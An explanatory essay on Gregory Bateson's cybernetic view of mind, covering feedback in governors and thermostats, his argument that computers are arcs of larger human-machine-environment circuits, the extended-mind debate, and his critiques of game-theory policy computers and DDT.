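# Gregory Bateson on computers, machines and where mind resides

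## Bateson and the cybernetic idea of mind

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist who helped found cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through the effects of their own actions. He held that mind belongs to whole circuits of people, tools and surroundings, so he denied that a computer by itself thinks. In the 1930s he worked among the Iatmul people of New Guinea, where he described rivalries in which each side's behaviour provoked more of the same from the other. He could only partly explain why such spirals do not always end in breakdown, because he lacked the idea of negative feedback, in which the result of an action reduces the error that prompted it. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) recalled first hearing of the idea at a Macy Foundation conference in 1942, where Warren McCulloch and Julian Bigelow were talking excitedly about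 feedback. After the war he asked the foundation for a meeting on the subject and learned that McCulloch was already to chair one. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) dates the resulting series to 1946–1953. The American Society for Cybernetics lists Bateson in the core group at the first meeting, in March 1946, along with the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, then his wife.

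### The governor

Bateson's standard example of a circuit was the steam engine with a governor. The governor is a pair of weighted arms on a spindle turned by the engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage cuts the fuel supply. When it slows, as when climbing a hill, the arms drop and more fuel reaches the cylinder, which drives the flywheel back up to speed. The path runs from flywheel to governor to fuel to cylinder and back to the flywheel. A circuit is a closed path like this one, along which the effects of an action return and alter the next action.

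The engine's behavior depends heavily on how one link is connected. If the mechanic sets up the governor so that wider arms mean more fuel, a small increase in speed produces a larger one, and the engine keeps accelerating until a part breaks or the fuel duct can deliver no more. Bateson called this runaway.

On his account, differences travel round the circuit. The arms respond to the difference between the engine's actual speed and the speed its builders intended, and this difference has no weight or location. Bateson defines a unit of information as "a difference which makes a difference", that is, a contrast that has an effect further along the circuit. Each part turns the difference it receives into another, so a change in speed becomes a change in the angle of the arms, which in turn changes the fuel supply. He was careful to distinguish this from one billiard ball pushing another.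 A kick supplies the energy that moves a stone, but it mainly triggers a dog to move with energy from its own metabolism. Even something that does not happen can have effects in this way. In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson (1979) gives the example of an unsent tax declaration, which supplies no energy but still prompts the tax office to act.

Early governors often worked badly. Some engines ran away, others swung above and below the right speed without settling, and the engineers could not predict from a blueprint how an engine would behave. They took the problem to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who published his analysis in 1868. According to Bateson, the engineers had described how each part acts on the next but had left out time. A correction comes some time after the disturbance, and its size depends on an error that has changed in the meantime.

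In an illustration not taken from Bateson, an engine is running 8 units too fast, and on each cycle the governor subtracts *k* times the current error from its speed. The next error is therefore (1 − *k*) times the current one.

| *k* | Error on successive cycles | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | settles |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | swings ever more widely |
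| −0.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | runs away in one direction |

The last row describes a governor connected backwards. The third row is more instructive because every correction has the right sign and the engine still destroys itself. Inspecting the governor alone is not enough to find *k*. Suppose one unit of excess speed moves the arms one degree, one degree cuts the fuel by half a measure, and one measure of fuel adds one unit of speed. Multiplying the three gives *k* = 0.5, and the engine settles. If a stronger cylinder turns each measure of fuel into five units of speed, *k* rises to 2.5 and the machine shakes itself to pieces, even though the governor is unchanged.

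Delay causes a similar problem. With *k* = 1 and no delay, the error vanishes in one cycle. If the correction is based on a reading one cycle old, the errors run 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0 and then repeat indefinitely.

This is what Bateson meant when he wrote that stability depends on the combined effect of all the transformations around the circuit and on the time a message takes to travel around it, and that the governor controls neither. In 1979 he overstated the point when he wrote that the equations linking successive parts do not determine the time constants of the whole. In the example, those equations do determine the outcome once every link and delay is known, but the outcome can't be worked out from any single part.

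Engineers can reduce such swings by adding another layer of control. In *For God's Sake, Margaret* (Brand, Bateson and Mead, 1976), a conversation with Mead and the editor Stewart Brand, Bateson described an automatic steering machine that holds a ship on an easterly course. The machine turns the rudder according to the compass error, but the ship's momentum carries it past east, and it yaws from side to side across the Atlantic, which engineers call hunting. A second device, which responds to the first one's corrections, fixes this by measuring how fast the error is shrinking and easing off the rudder before the ship reaches its heading.

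### The thermostat and its setting

Neither device on the ship chooses the destination. In a 1966 lecture, Bateson used a household thermostat to separate choosing a goal from keeping to it. The weather cools the room, a switch turns on the furnace, the room warms, and the switch turns the furnace off. The temperature moves up and down around a level that someone has chosen on the dial. The weather can't change that level. If the house has felt cold all week, the occupant has to move the dial, and the system then works around the new level. Bateson called the chosen level the "bias" of the system, meaning its setting, and suggested that changing it is comparable to changing an attitude.

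Bateson wanted to apply this distinction to history. He thought events that play out under one setting were trivial compared with the moments when the setting itself changes, and his main example was the Treaty of Versailles. In his reading, the Allies drew Germany into surrender with soft terms and then imposed hard ones, and this deceit changed what nations expected of one another for generations. Historians would want more than a lecture as evidence for that claim, but the logical point does not depend on it. A system can correct its errors perfectly while working around the wrong setting, and its corrections will not reveal that the setting is wrong.

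The occupant who turns the thermostat dial is also responding to a difference, between the room's temperature and the temperature they want. The setting is therefore fixed if one considers only the furnace circuit, but variable if one considers the slower circuit that includes the occupant.

### Criteria of mind

From machines of this sort Bateson moved to a general claim about minds. In a paper of 1969 to a conference on mental health in Hawaii, Bateson listed four minimal characteristics that he would accept as marks of mind:

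- The system operates with and upon differences.
- It consists of closed loops or networks of pathways that carry differences, and transformed versions of them, from part to part.
- In many of its events the responding part supplies the energy, as the dog does and the stone does not.
- It corrects itself, towards a steady state or towards runaway, and this implies trial and error.

Any system with the right structure has these characteristics, he argued. They are immanent in it, meaning that they are present in the working of the whole rather than in one privileged part or something outside. The fourth item seems odd, since runaway looks like a failure of self-correction. Bateson helps explain it in a related 1971 essay, where he speaks of systems that correct themselves towards an optimum or towards the maximum of some variable. A system that pursues "more" without limit still responds to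 differences and adjusts. He did not use "mind" in this sense as a term of praise, and he told his audience of mental health professionals that the minds he was describing were only too capable of insanity.

The 1979 list has six criteria. Three restate difference, circular causation and the independent energy supply from the earlier list, and the other three add to it. Self-correction is no longer a separate criterion. Bateson treats it as something that systems meeting the criteria can do, and derives purpose and choice from it.

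One of Bateson's criteria is that a mind must consist of interacting parts. He directed this against the novelist Samuel Butler and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who had credited the smallest particles with some mental striving. Bateson objected that if a thing without parts could have a mind, nothing would be left to explain the mind with. Another criterion is that an effect is a coded version of its cause, which his talk of transformed differences had already implied. For example, the angle of the governor's arms varies regularly with the engine's speed but does not resemble it.

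The sixth criterion is that some messages are about other messages, or about the context that gives them meaning. Bateson borrowed the term "logical types" from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead to distinguish these levels. His best evidence came from a dolphin at the Oceanic Institute in Hawaii. In each session, trainers rewarded her only for behaviour that they had not rewarded in the session before. For fourteen sessions she mostly repeated, without success, whatever had last earned her a fish. Before the fifteenth she appeared much excited, and she then produced eight conspicuous pieces of behaviour, four of which observers had never seen in her species. No single reward could have taught her that the task was to do something new, since that lesson lay in the pattern across sessions. The sudden change is hard to describe as learning one more trick, even though the experiment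 was less clean than the summary suggests. The trainers broke their own schedule many times by giving her unearned fish, because being in the wrong disturbed her so much that it put her relationship with her trainer at risk.

Consciousness appears on neither list. Bateson used the word only for the experience of being aware of some products of perception but not of the processes behind them, and in 1979 he wrote that he knew of no material connecting it with the simpler phenomena he was describing. A reader who takes "mind" to mean inner experience will therefore misread him almost throughout. When he ascribes mental characteristics to a system, he is describing how it is organised and leaving open whether it feels like anything to be that system.

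This allowed him to extend the idea to a redwood forest or a coral reef. If the population of some species in a forest rises or falls unusually in one year, it tends to return to its usual level within a few more. Each organism runs on its own metabolism, and the whole system corrects itself. Bateson admitted that he could not point to any part of a forest that gathers information as the governor does. He supposed that the supplies of food, water and light themselves act as the signals, but he knew of no study that had examined them that way. The forest plainly shows circular causation, but Bateson only conjectured that it also works by coded difference.

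Societies gave him firmer ground, at least for runaway. The English mathematician L. F. Richardson had modelled an arms race with a pair of equations, and Bateson took them up because they matched what he had seen among the Iatmul. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two nations. Each arms in response to the other, and the expense holds each back:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx*  
d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny*

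Without the terms in *m* and *n*, which Richardson called fatigue, both stocks grow exponentially. With these terms, the race dies down only if *mn* is greater than *ab*. Neither government can check that condition from its own two coefficients, just as the engineer could not find *k* by examining the governor. In the 1976 conversation, Bateson recalled asking Richardson about nations that are provoked to aggression by the other side's weakness. Richardson worked out the algebra and advised nations to avoid that situation altogether.

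### Can one part control the whole?

Bateson drew from this the political conclusion that no part of a system with mental characteristics can have unilateral control over the whole. In the 1971 essay, he wrote that the name "governor" is misleading if it suggests a part that rules the rest. The governor acts on the engine's speed, but that speed depends on fuel, load and cylinder, and on what the governor did on the previous trip round the circuit. It does not control the delays or the strength of the other links. A human governor in a social system works under the same limits.

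In the 1969 paper, Bateson used the example of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. He argued that Goebbels could not simply control German opinion, because he needed spies, legmen or opinion polls to learn what Germans were thinking. Goebbels then had to adjust his message to the reports and find out how people responded to the new version. Bateson called belief in one-way power a myth, but a self-validating one, because people who hold it use weapons, jails and mental hospitals and so make the world resemble their belief.

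Part of this is true by definition. If unilateral control means that A shapes B while nothing in B affects what A does, then any feedback from B to A rules it out. The substantive claim is that real rulers depend on such feedback, and the Goebbels example makes that plausible. But a ruler can depend on feedback and still have far more influence than the ruled. For example, two parties might start 100 units apart and adjust to each other in rounds, with the first closing a tenth of the remaining gap each time and the second closing eight tenths. They meet about 11 units from where the first began and 89 from where the second did, so although each responded to the other throughout, the first had eight times as much effect as the second.

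Comparing Goebbels to a thermostat shows a second kind of inequality, which Bateson does not address in his example. Reports of the public mood changed what Goebbels said, but nothing in the example suggests that they changed his aims. He used the feedback as a thermostat uses temperature readings, to maintain a goal already set, and Germans who disliked that goal had no way to change it. A ruler who has to listen to the public in order to control it is still in control, and listening may make that control more effective.

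Damaging a complex system takes even less control than steering it. Bateson observed that a human being needs rather little energy to destroy other people or the integration of a society. His argument therefore gives reason to doubt that anyone can direct such a system from one point and get only the intended result. It does not show that power within the system is evenly spread, or that those who hold most of it will suffer the consequences of their mistakes.

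## Does a computer think? The person, the computer and the environment

Bateson turned to computers right after claiming that no part of a circuit controls the whole. If mental characteristics belong to the whole circuit, no single part thinks by itself, however intricate it is. In his 1969 paper he told the Hawaii conference that a computer does not think, and that "the man plus the computer plus the environment" thinks and proceeds by trial and error. He called the boundaries between these three "purely artificial, fictitious lines", because information passes across them. In the 1971 essay he described the computer as "an arc of a larger circuit which always includes a man" and an environment that supplies information and is affected by the computer's output. An arc is a part that turns inputs into outputs, which other parts of the circuit then carry back to it.

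The 1971 essay is mainly about alcoholism. Bateson thought that drinkers who rely on willpower mistakenly imagine a conscious self that is separate from the rest of the personality and commands it. In his view, locating the thinking in the computer is the same kind of mistake.

Both texts rely on one argument, which runs in four steps:

1. To think is to proceed by trial and error round a closed circuit, so that the result of one attempt alters the next.
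2. The main business of a computer is to turn differences at its input into differences at its output.
3. People and the environment carry the output back to the input. Someone reads the result, acts on it, sees what happens and enters new figures.
4. The trial and error therefore belongs to the person, the computer and the environment together.

Suppose, in an example that is not Bateson's, that an engineer needs a beam that will bear 900 kilograms, and her computer calculates the load from the beam's depth. She enters 10 centimetres and it prints 400. She enters 20 and it prints 1,600, which would mean paying for more timber than she needs. She enters 15 and it prints 900. Each time, the computer multiplied the square of the depth by four, and its second calculation did not depend on the failure of the first. The trial and error lies in the sequence 10, 20, 15, which came from the engineer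 reading each result and entering a new depth, so it involves both her and the computer. It also involves the environment once builders put up the beam, because if the beam sags, she will have to go back to the formula.

Bateson's denial therefore does not depend on how hard the calculation is. A machine that did in a second what takes a mathematician a year would still be an arc if it only turned inputs into outputs. A much simpler device that read a thermometer and switched on a fan would be a complete circuit, and Bateson pointed out that a computer may contain such a device to keep itself cool. He conceded that the computer shows mental characteristics with regard to its own temperature, and in 1969 he even said that it "is doing some simple thinking within itself".

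Bateson denied just as firmly that the mind is in the brain. In 1971 he asked whether a computer can think and whether the mind is in the brain, and answered no to both, with the same exception. Mind is present in the circuits that close inside the brain, but other circuits close only through the rest of the body or the surroundings. *Form, Substance, and Difference* (1970), a lecture he gave in New York, describes his own brain as a "fancy piece of computing machinery", so he was not defending a special human gift against machines. A note to the lecture adds that each relay in a digital computer has its own source of energy, which is one of his criteria of mind. The computer also works on differences, and for its main work it lacks only a closed circuit.

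Although the brain and the computer are both arcs of the larger circuit, they are less alike than the paired denials suggest, because much more of the trial and error is completed inside the brain. The engineer remembers that 10 centimetres was too shallow, keeps the figure of 900 in mind, and can imagine trying a depth before she types it. These loops are completed inside her head, so Bateson's exception covers them. She could do the sums on paper if the computer broke down, but the trials would stop if she went home.

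### The axe, the stick and the boundary rule

Bateson's favourite illustration was a man felling a tree with an axe. Each stroke depends on the shape of the cut left by the last one. Differences in the cut face of the tree become differences in the man's retina, then in his brain, his muscles and the movement of the axe, which makes a new difference in the tree. To explain why the axe lands where it does, one has to follow this whole loop, stroke after stroke.

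People ordinarily say "I cut down the tree", as if a self-contained agent had acted on a self-contained object. Bateson objected that this sentence has the same grammar as one about a billiard ball hitting another, and so makes the self look like a thing. He told his New York audience that when he was cutting down a tree, he still thought "Gregory Bateson" was cutting it down. His account of the circuit explains how each stroke corrects the last, but the ordinary sentence is still useful in other ways, such as when the owner of the wood wants to know who chose that tree.

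His other example was a blind man finding his way with a stick. Does the man's self begin at the tip of the stick, at the handle, or halfway up? Bateson answered that the question is nonsense, because the stick is a pathway for differences and a line drawn anywhere across it cuts the circuit that guides the man's steps. The New Atlantis' *The Blind Man’s Stick* notes that the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had already used a blind man's cane to ask where perception ends.

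In the 1970 lecture Bateson turned this answer into a rule that how far an individual mind extends depends on what one is trying to explain. The boundary must not cut any pathway "in ways which leave things inexplicable". To explain how the blind man gets along the street, one needs the street, the stick and the man. The stick no longer matters when he sits down to lunch and one wants to understand his eating. Bateson also counted as part of the mind any memory and stored data relevant to the behaviour being explained.

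The 1970 rule does not fit well with Bateson's remark a year earlier that the lines are fictitious, because under the rule the same boundary is wrong while the man is walking and right while he is eating. The remark makes more sense if Bateson meant only that a particular process of trial and error need not end at the surface of a body or a machine. Even so, "purely artificial" was too strong, and the 1970 rule states his view better.

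Applied to the engineer, the rule gives different boundaries for different questions. To explain why the machine printed 1,600, one needs only the program and the figure 20, so the boundary can be drawn round the computer. To explain why the beam is 15 centimetres deep, one also needs the required load, the price of timber and the two earlier attempts, which lie outside the computer. Even when the boundary is rightly drawn round the computer, it doesn't enclose a mind in Bateson's sense, because no trial and error over depths goes on inside it. The rule settles which system to look at, and one then needs the criteria of mind to judge whether that system has mental characteristics.

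In the 1976 conversation with Mead and Brand, Bateson criticised computer science for looking at the wrong system. He sketched a circuit and said that engineers cut it in two places, call one cut the input and the other the output, and work on the box in between. He called computer science "the science of these boxes" and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics "the science of the whole circuit". The circuit may contain any number of boxes, and it includes the person studying it. By then he was calling the lines round the box "conceptual", a milder word than "fictitious".

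Bateson's complaint is only half fair to engineers. The stability of a steam engine depends on all its links together, but somebody first has to measure each link, which means studying boxes. The complaint is stronger against people who study the box and then say where the thinking is.

### Part of the thinking, or only connected to it?

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) later reached a similar position through a different argument in *The extended mind*, which does not cite Bateson. Claparède-Petitpierre (2023), in *Le servo-mécanisme et l’amibe*, uses their vocabulary to describe Bateson's ecology of mind as an extended and embedded view of how organisms and environments are coupled. One of Clark and Chalmers's cases is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. According to the measurements they cite, rotating a shape 90 degrees on screen takes about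 300 milliseconds, including selecting the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, before they have decided where to put it. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process in the world is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking "were it done in the head".

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and does the same. In Clark and Chalmers' view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. The information in the notebook counts as a belief because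 he consults the notebook constantly, can get at the information easily and trusts it automatically. They add, with less confidence, that he must have consciously accepted the information at some earlier time.

One argument in Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" comes close to Bateson's contrast between boxes and circuits. Clark and Chalmers treat rearranging the tiles as part of how a Scrabble player finds a word. The player can always be described instead as a mind that sends out actions (moving the tiles) and takes in inputs (seeing the new arrangement), but they consider that description needlessly complicated.

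The two accounts differ over what happens when the tool is not in use. Otto doesn't take his notebook into the shower, but Clark and Chalmers say that he keeps his belief there, as Inga keeps hers while asleep. They are describing a lasting state of a person, so they need a reliable connection that survives interruptions. Bateson was asking what explains a given piece of behaviour, so the blind man's stick can be part of the system while he walks and drop out when he sits down to lunch. This makes Bateson's version easier to defend for a tool that someone uses once, but less useful for describing what a person is like over time.

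Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accepted that thinking could in principle extend beyond the skull, but argued that nobody had made a case that it now does. Their *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke at Clark's expense, in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They object that being coupled to a thinker does not make a thing part of the thinking, just as nerves that drive a muscle are coupled to it without being part of it. To show that something is part of a thinking process, they argue, one first needs an account of what makes a process cognitive.

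The joke is not an objection to Bateson's view, because he never supposed that the axe thinks, and he said that the brain does not do the thinking alone either. Clark (2006) defended his own view in the same way. Coupling is supposed to make the pencil part of a system that thinks, without making the pencil itself a thinker. Similarly, a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think that it sees a spiral, but nobody infers from this that the neuron has no part in the monkey's seeing.

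A harder version of the objection grants that the engineer and her computer form a single system but holds that all the thinking happens in her part of it. Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, draws attention to Adams and Aizawa's distinction between a cognitive system that extends beyond the body and cognition that does so. He illustrates the general point with a shovel. He may be unable to dig a hole without it, but his muscles do not extend into it.

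Bateson's boundary rule answers some of this by separating things that carry differences round the circuit from things that only have to be present. The woodcutter needs oxygen to keep working, but the oxygen carries no information about where his last stroke landed. The cut face shows him that, and the axe carries his correction back to it. Likewise, the digger feels a stone through the shovel and shifts the next thrust. The rule therefore gives a reason to include the axe and the shovel without including everything else the worker depends on. Bateson could agree that no muscle extends into the shovel, since he located the trial and error in the circuit and made no claim about muscles.

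However, the rule cannot show that a part needed to explain the behaviour is also part of a mind. Bateson based that claim on treating mind as "synonymous with cybernetic system". He does at least have an account of what makes a process mental, which Adams and Aizawa say their opponents lack. In their own account, thinking must involve states that have meaning in their own right, unlike written words, whose meaning rests on convention. They also hold that thinking follows principles found in the brain, such as those of memory and perception. Tools, they argue, work in so many different ways that no single science could cover both brains and tools.

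Cybernetics might seem to be such a science, because the effect of gain and delay on stability is the same whether the correction passes through a governor, a helmsman or a pair of governments. But Adams and Aizawa could reply that physics also applies on both sides of the skull, and nobody concludes that all physical processes are thought. They would want to know why the laws of feedback are laws of thinking. Bateson's answer is that by thinking he means trial and error, and a reader who means something else has no reason to accept his conclusion about the axe.

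### Minds everywhere

Bateson's definition also makes minds very common. By his 1969 criteria, a thermostat and furnace have mental characteristics, and so does the system that keeps a woodcutter's body temperature steady while he fells the tree. If twenty people share a computer, they may form twenty circuits with it or one, depending on the question. Bateson accepted this, calling the elementary circuit "the simplest unit of mind" and describing a hierarchy of systems within systems, any of which could be called an individual mind. He considered more complicated systems "perhaps more worthy" of the name but did not say how complicated a system had to be. His 1979 criteria are somewhat stricter because they require messages about other messages, which a plain governor does not obviously have.

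Bateson's low standard did little harm to his own purpose, which was to get people to look for the whole loop before explaining behaviour. It helps to use the same description for an engine and a woodcutter when both correct their errors in the same way. But his answer may disappoint someone who asks whether a computer thinks, because that person usually wants to know whether it reasons, understands anything or perhaps is conscious. His answer settles none of those questions, since it changes from "no" to "in one respect, yes" when someone installs a temperature-controlled fan.

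The first step of the argument, that thinking is trial and error round a closed circuit, is a definition. One can judge it by how much it helps to explain, but no computer could prove it false. The second and third steps are factual claims about how computers worked and how people used them. The claim that the circuit "always" includes a man is also factual, because Bateson's criteria of mind don't require a person. His standard example, the steam engine with a governor, runs without a person in the circuit. So does the guided missile he mentioned in 1976, which measures the angle between its heading and its target and uses it to correct its course.

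In the same conversation, Bateson described how mechanical parts replaced people on the steam engine. On the first engines, somebody opened and closed the valves by hand. Then engineers had the flywheel work the valves, which "displaced a small boy", and the governor displaced another boy, who had kept the engine at a constant speed. In both cases the path stayed closed without the boy. Bateson also recalled John Stroud's research on the psychology of people who work between one machine and another, such as an anti-aircraft gun crew. These people were arcs in the same sense as the computer.

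The engineer in the beam example could be replaced as easily as the boy. A few more lines of code could compare each load with 900 and choose the next depth, so that all three trials ran inside the machine. By Bateson's criteria, that part of the computer's main work would then be a mental process, as its temperature control already was. A machine that closes its own loop is a counterexample to his description of computers, but it fits his definition of mind.

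## Foreign-policy computers and DDT: how technology serves conscious purpose

A circuit can correct its own errors and still serve a foolish aim. In two papers of the late 1960s, Bateson argued that deliberate human aims are often foolish in a particular way, and that modern technology had made this dangerous. He gave the first, *Conscious Purpose versus Nature*, as a lecture to the Congress on the Dialectics of Liberation, a two-week gathering of radical writers, activists and psychiatrists in London. The reprint in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* dates the lecture to August 1968, but the congress took place a year earlier, and the catalogue of Villon Films' *Dialectics Of Liberation* collection dates the transcript to 17 July 1967. The second was a position paper for a conference he chaired in Austria in July 1968.

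### What purpose leaves out

Bateson argued that people can be conscious of only part of what happens in their minds, just as a television screen cannot show everything that happens inside the television. Any circuit added to report on more of the television would be one more thing to report on. Partial awareness might do little harm if it were a fair sample of the mind, but he thought that people become aware mainly of what bears on their purposes. He used "conscious purpose" to mean the deliberate pursuit of a chosen end by the shortest visible chain of means.

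The 1968 paper describes the error that results. Someone wants D, sees that B leads to C and that C leads to D, and therefore does B. Each link may be real, but if D also acts back on B, or if other parts of the system respond to C, the planner has mistaken an arc for the whole circuit. Bateson's example was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. The ban cut off the legal supply, bootleggers made up for it, and police forces changed to deal with the bootleggers. He remarked that one could expect the bootleggers, and possibly the police, to favour keeping the ban when repeal came up.

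He made a similar complaint about medicine, which he called "a bag of tricks". He said doctors decide to get rid of polio, find a vaccine and turn to cancer, but learn very little about how the body regulates itself as a whole. He accepted that some of the tricks were very valuable. Polio is an awkward example for him, because the vaccine worked and he pointed to no harm that resulted from it. A plan that ignores a feedback loop will often succeed if the loop is weak or slow, and Bateson did not explain how to recognise those cases beforehand.

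Bateson was also tentative about his psychology, writing in the 1968 paper that very little was known about how the mind selects what reaches awareness, and that the effects of consciousness on the rest of the mind were "almost unknown". His point about planning can hold without this theory. Legislators may fail to foresee bootleggers simply because nobody asked who would supply alcohol after a ban.

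Bateson acknowledged that people had acted on purposes for at least a million years, so he had to explain why this had become an urgent problem. In his retelling of the Eden story, Adam stacks one box on another to reach an apple and is so delighted that he starts to do everything by plan. The topsoil disappears, and Adam blames a vengeful God. Bateson thought that people with pesticides, aircraft and modern weapons could now do similar damage to their whole environment, "with the very best of conscious intentions".

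Organisations make the narrowing worse. Companies, political parties, unions and nations have something like the legal status of persons, but Bateson described them as aggregates of parts of persons. In his example, when Mr Smith enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the company's purposes. Bateson added that "mercifully" Mr Smith can't entirely do this, and some company decisions still draw on wider and wiser parts of his mind.

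### The best move under the rules

A program that calculates a company's or a nation's best move has no such wider parts to draw on. Bateson described one in *From Versailles to Cybernetics*, the April 1966 lecture in which he used the thermostat to explain changes of setting. He told his audience at a California college that the state departments of several nations were using computers and game theory, the mathematics of choosing moves when the result also depends on what others do. He named no country and gave no source, so we have only his word for what governments were doing.

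Officials write down what seem to be the rules of international rivalry, add the distribution of weapons, strategic points and grievances, and ask a computer which move will best reduce their chances of losing. Suppose, in an example that is not Bateson's, that two rival nations must each choose whether to arm. Their analysts give a nation 4 points for arming while the rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both arm, and 1 for holding back while the rival arms. Arming scores better whatever the rival does, so each computer recommends it. Both computers have calculated correctly, but each nation ends up with 2 points when both could have had 3.

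Bateson objected to the rules that people had fed into the computers. In the example, the rules give the most points to a nation that arms alone, which assumes that each government wants an advantage over the other. Following the advice affirms the rules, because when one government arms, the other's analysts see what looks like proof of that assumption and enter it again with more confidence. Each side's moves change the other's next move, but nothing in the procedure changes the rules, just as a thermostat's corrections don't change its setting. Bateson expected the rules to become more rigid as both sides continued.

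Bateson thought the rules themselves needed changing, and that this called for a different kind of message. "Let's play chess" is not a move in chess, and an offer to make peace on certain terms is not one of the tricks of battle. People have long felt that treachery in a truce is worse than trickery in battle, and Bateson took this as a sign that they already recognise the difference.

A defender of game theory could reply that analysts can add a treaty with inspections to the list of moves, or compare one set of rules with another. The scores in the example already show that both nations would gain from an agreement. So Bateson's objection applies only to officials who ask just for the best next move. He did not oppose computers themselves, and wrote in a 1970 essay on cities that a wise civilisation might well include them.

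Governments could lock themselves into rivalries before they had computers. On Bateson's account, the computer adds an excuse. He said people are tempted to obey it because someone who follows the computer is "a little less responsible" than someone who makes up their own mind. But he also argued that whoever acts on the advice has supported the rules behind it, which removes most of the excuse. The officials chose those rules, entered the figures and carried out the move. Bateson's argument doesn't show that they are less responsible, even if they may feel that way.

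### DDT and the three causes

The history of the insecticide DDT offers a better-documented test. In March 1970, Bateson testified about it to a Hawaii state senate committee on behalf of a University of Hawaii committee on ecology. He supported a bill to set up a state environmental office and an environmental centre at the university. The bill later passed.

The 1939 discovery that DDT kills insects won a Nobel Prize. People wanted DDT to increase harvests and to protect troops and others from malaria. Bateson called it an ad hoc measure that relieved problems connected with population growth without addressing the growth itself. By 1950, he said, scientists knew that it was seriously toxic to many other animals. He concluded that the world had become addicted to DDT, because by then manufacturers had committed themselves to producing it, the target insects were becoming resistant, the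 animals that ate those insects were dying, and the human population had grown with DDT's help.

The 1968 paper explains what he meant by addiction. A system that adjusts to an outside influence can come to depend on it. The loss of predators shows how this might happen with an insecticide. In a simple model, again not Bateson's, *x* is the number of pests, *y* is the number of predators that live on them, and *s* is the rate at which spraying kills both:

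d*x*/d*t* = 0.5*x* − 0.01*xy* − *sx*  
d*y*/d*t* = 0.001*xy* − 0.2*y* − *sy*

Without spraying, the populations balance at 200 pests and 50 predators. If *s* is 0.1, both fall at first, so the spray appears to work. But the new balance is 300 pests and 40 predators, because it now takes more pests to sustain predators that are also being poisoned. A farmer who sees the pests return has an obvious reason to spray more, which raises the balance again. A poison that spared the predators would leave the pests' balance at 200. Real fields are more complicated, but in this model "spray kills pests" is always true, and a farmer relying on it would still wrongly expect fewer pests in the long run.

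The American record supports only part of Bateson's account. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), use in the United States peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959 and had fallen to just under 12 million by the early 1970s. The agency attributed the decline to resistant insects, better substitutes, public concern and government restrictions. A fall of about 85 per cent fits poorly with Bateson's comparison of DDT use to addiction. He also told the senators that "finally in 1970, we begin to prohibit or control this danger", but the Forest Service had banned spraying near water on its lands in 1957, and the Department of Agriculture began phasing out its own use in 1958.

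Exports fit his description better. They rose from 12 per cent of production in 1950 to 67 per cent in 1969, and in 1970 they reached about 70 million pounds, nearly as much as Americans had used in their peak year. Manufacturers also fought to keep the American market. When the EPA moved to cancel the remaining uses, 31 companies that made DDT products asked for a hearing, which lasted seven months and included 125 expert witnesses. The agency cancelled nearly all crop uses, effective 31 December 1972, and the industry then sued unsuccessfully.

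Bateson traced DDT and other threats to three root causes: technological progress, population growth, and mistaken ideas about people and nature. He listed "it's us against the environment" and the belief that technology will solve everything among these ideas. He argued that each cause reinforces itself and the others. For example, a larger population needs new technology, which allows the population to grow.

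Bateson believed that technological progress, population growth and mistaken ideas were all necessary for the destruction of the world, so correcting any one of them would be enough to save it. That follows if the premise is true. But he also thought that nobody could now stop technological progress, and he offered no solution to population growth, so ideas were the only place left to start. The DDT ban raises a doubt about this, since it dealt with one serious danger while technology and the population both went on growing. Bateson could answer that public concern after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) was itself a change of ideas, though a much smaller one than he was asking for.

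His list of troubles also has a moral difficulty, because it includes population growth that DDT "permitted", and much of that growth consisted of people who did not die of malaria. In 1969 he had blamed a "fantastic compulsion to save individual lives" for the risk of world famine. If he counted saved lives as part of the problem, he ought to have said who should have gone without the cure, but he did not. EPA's *DDT*, updated in 2025, notes that an international treaty still allows DDT to be used against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

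### The forecasts and the birds

Bateson told the senators it was "reasonably certain" that all fish-eating birds were doomed, along with the land birds of prey and the birds that used to eat insect pests. He believed the DDT already in circulation would remain for twenty years even if everyone stopped using it at once.

Bateson was wrong about the birds. Bald eagles, which eat fish, had fallen to 417 known nesting pairs in the 48 adjoining states in 1963. *America's Bald Eagle Population Continues to Soar*, a 2021 announcement by the U.S. Department of the Interior, gives an estimate of more than 71,400 pairs and 316,700 birds. The 1963 figure covers only known pairs, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the increase is far too large for that to explain. Ospreys, which also eat fish, went from about 8,000 pairs in 1981 to between 16,000 and 19,000 in 2001, according to *North American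 osprey populations and contaminants*. All About Birds records that the peregrine falcon came off the US endangered species list in 1999 and the brown pelican in 2009.

The DDT ban was a major reason for the ospreys' recovery. EPA (1983) reported that government researchers had traced the thinning of eggshells to DDE, a breakdown product of DDT. The Virginia Institute of Marine Science's *Conservation Status* page credits the ospreys' return mainly to the ban, and adds that people reintroduced birds and built nesting platforms, which also helped.

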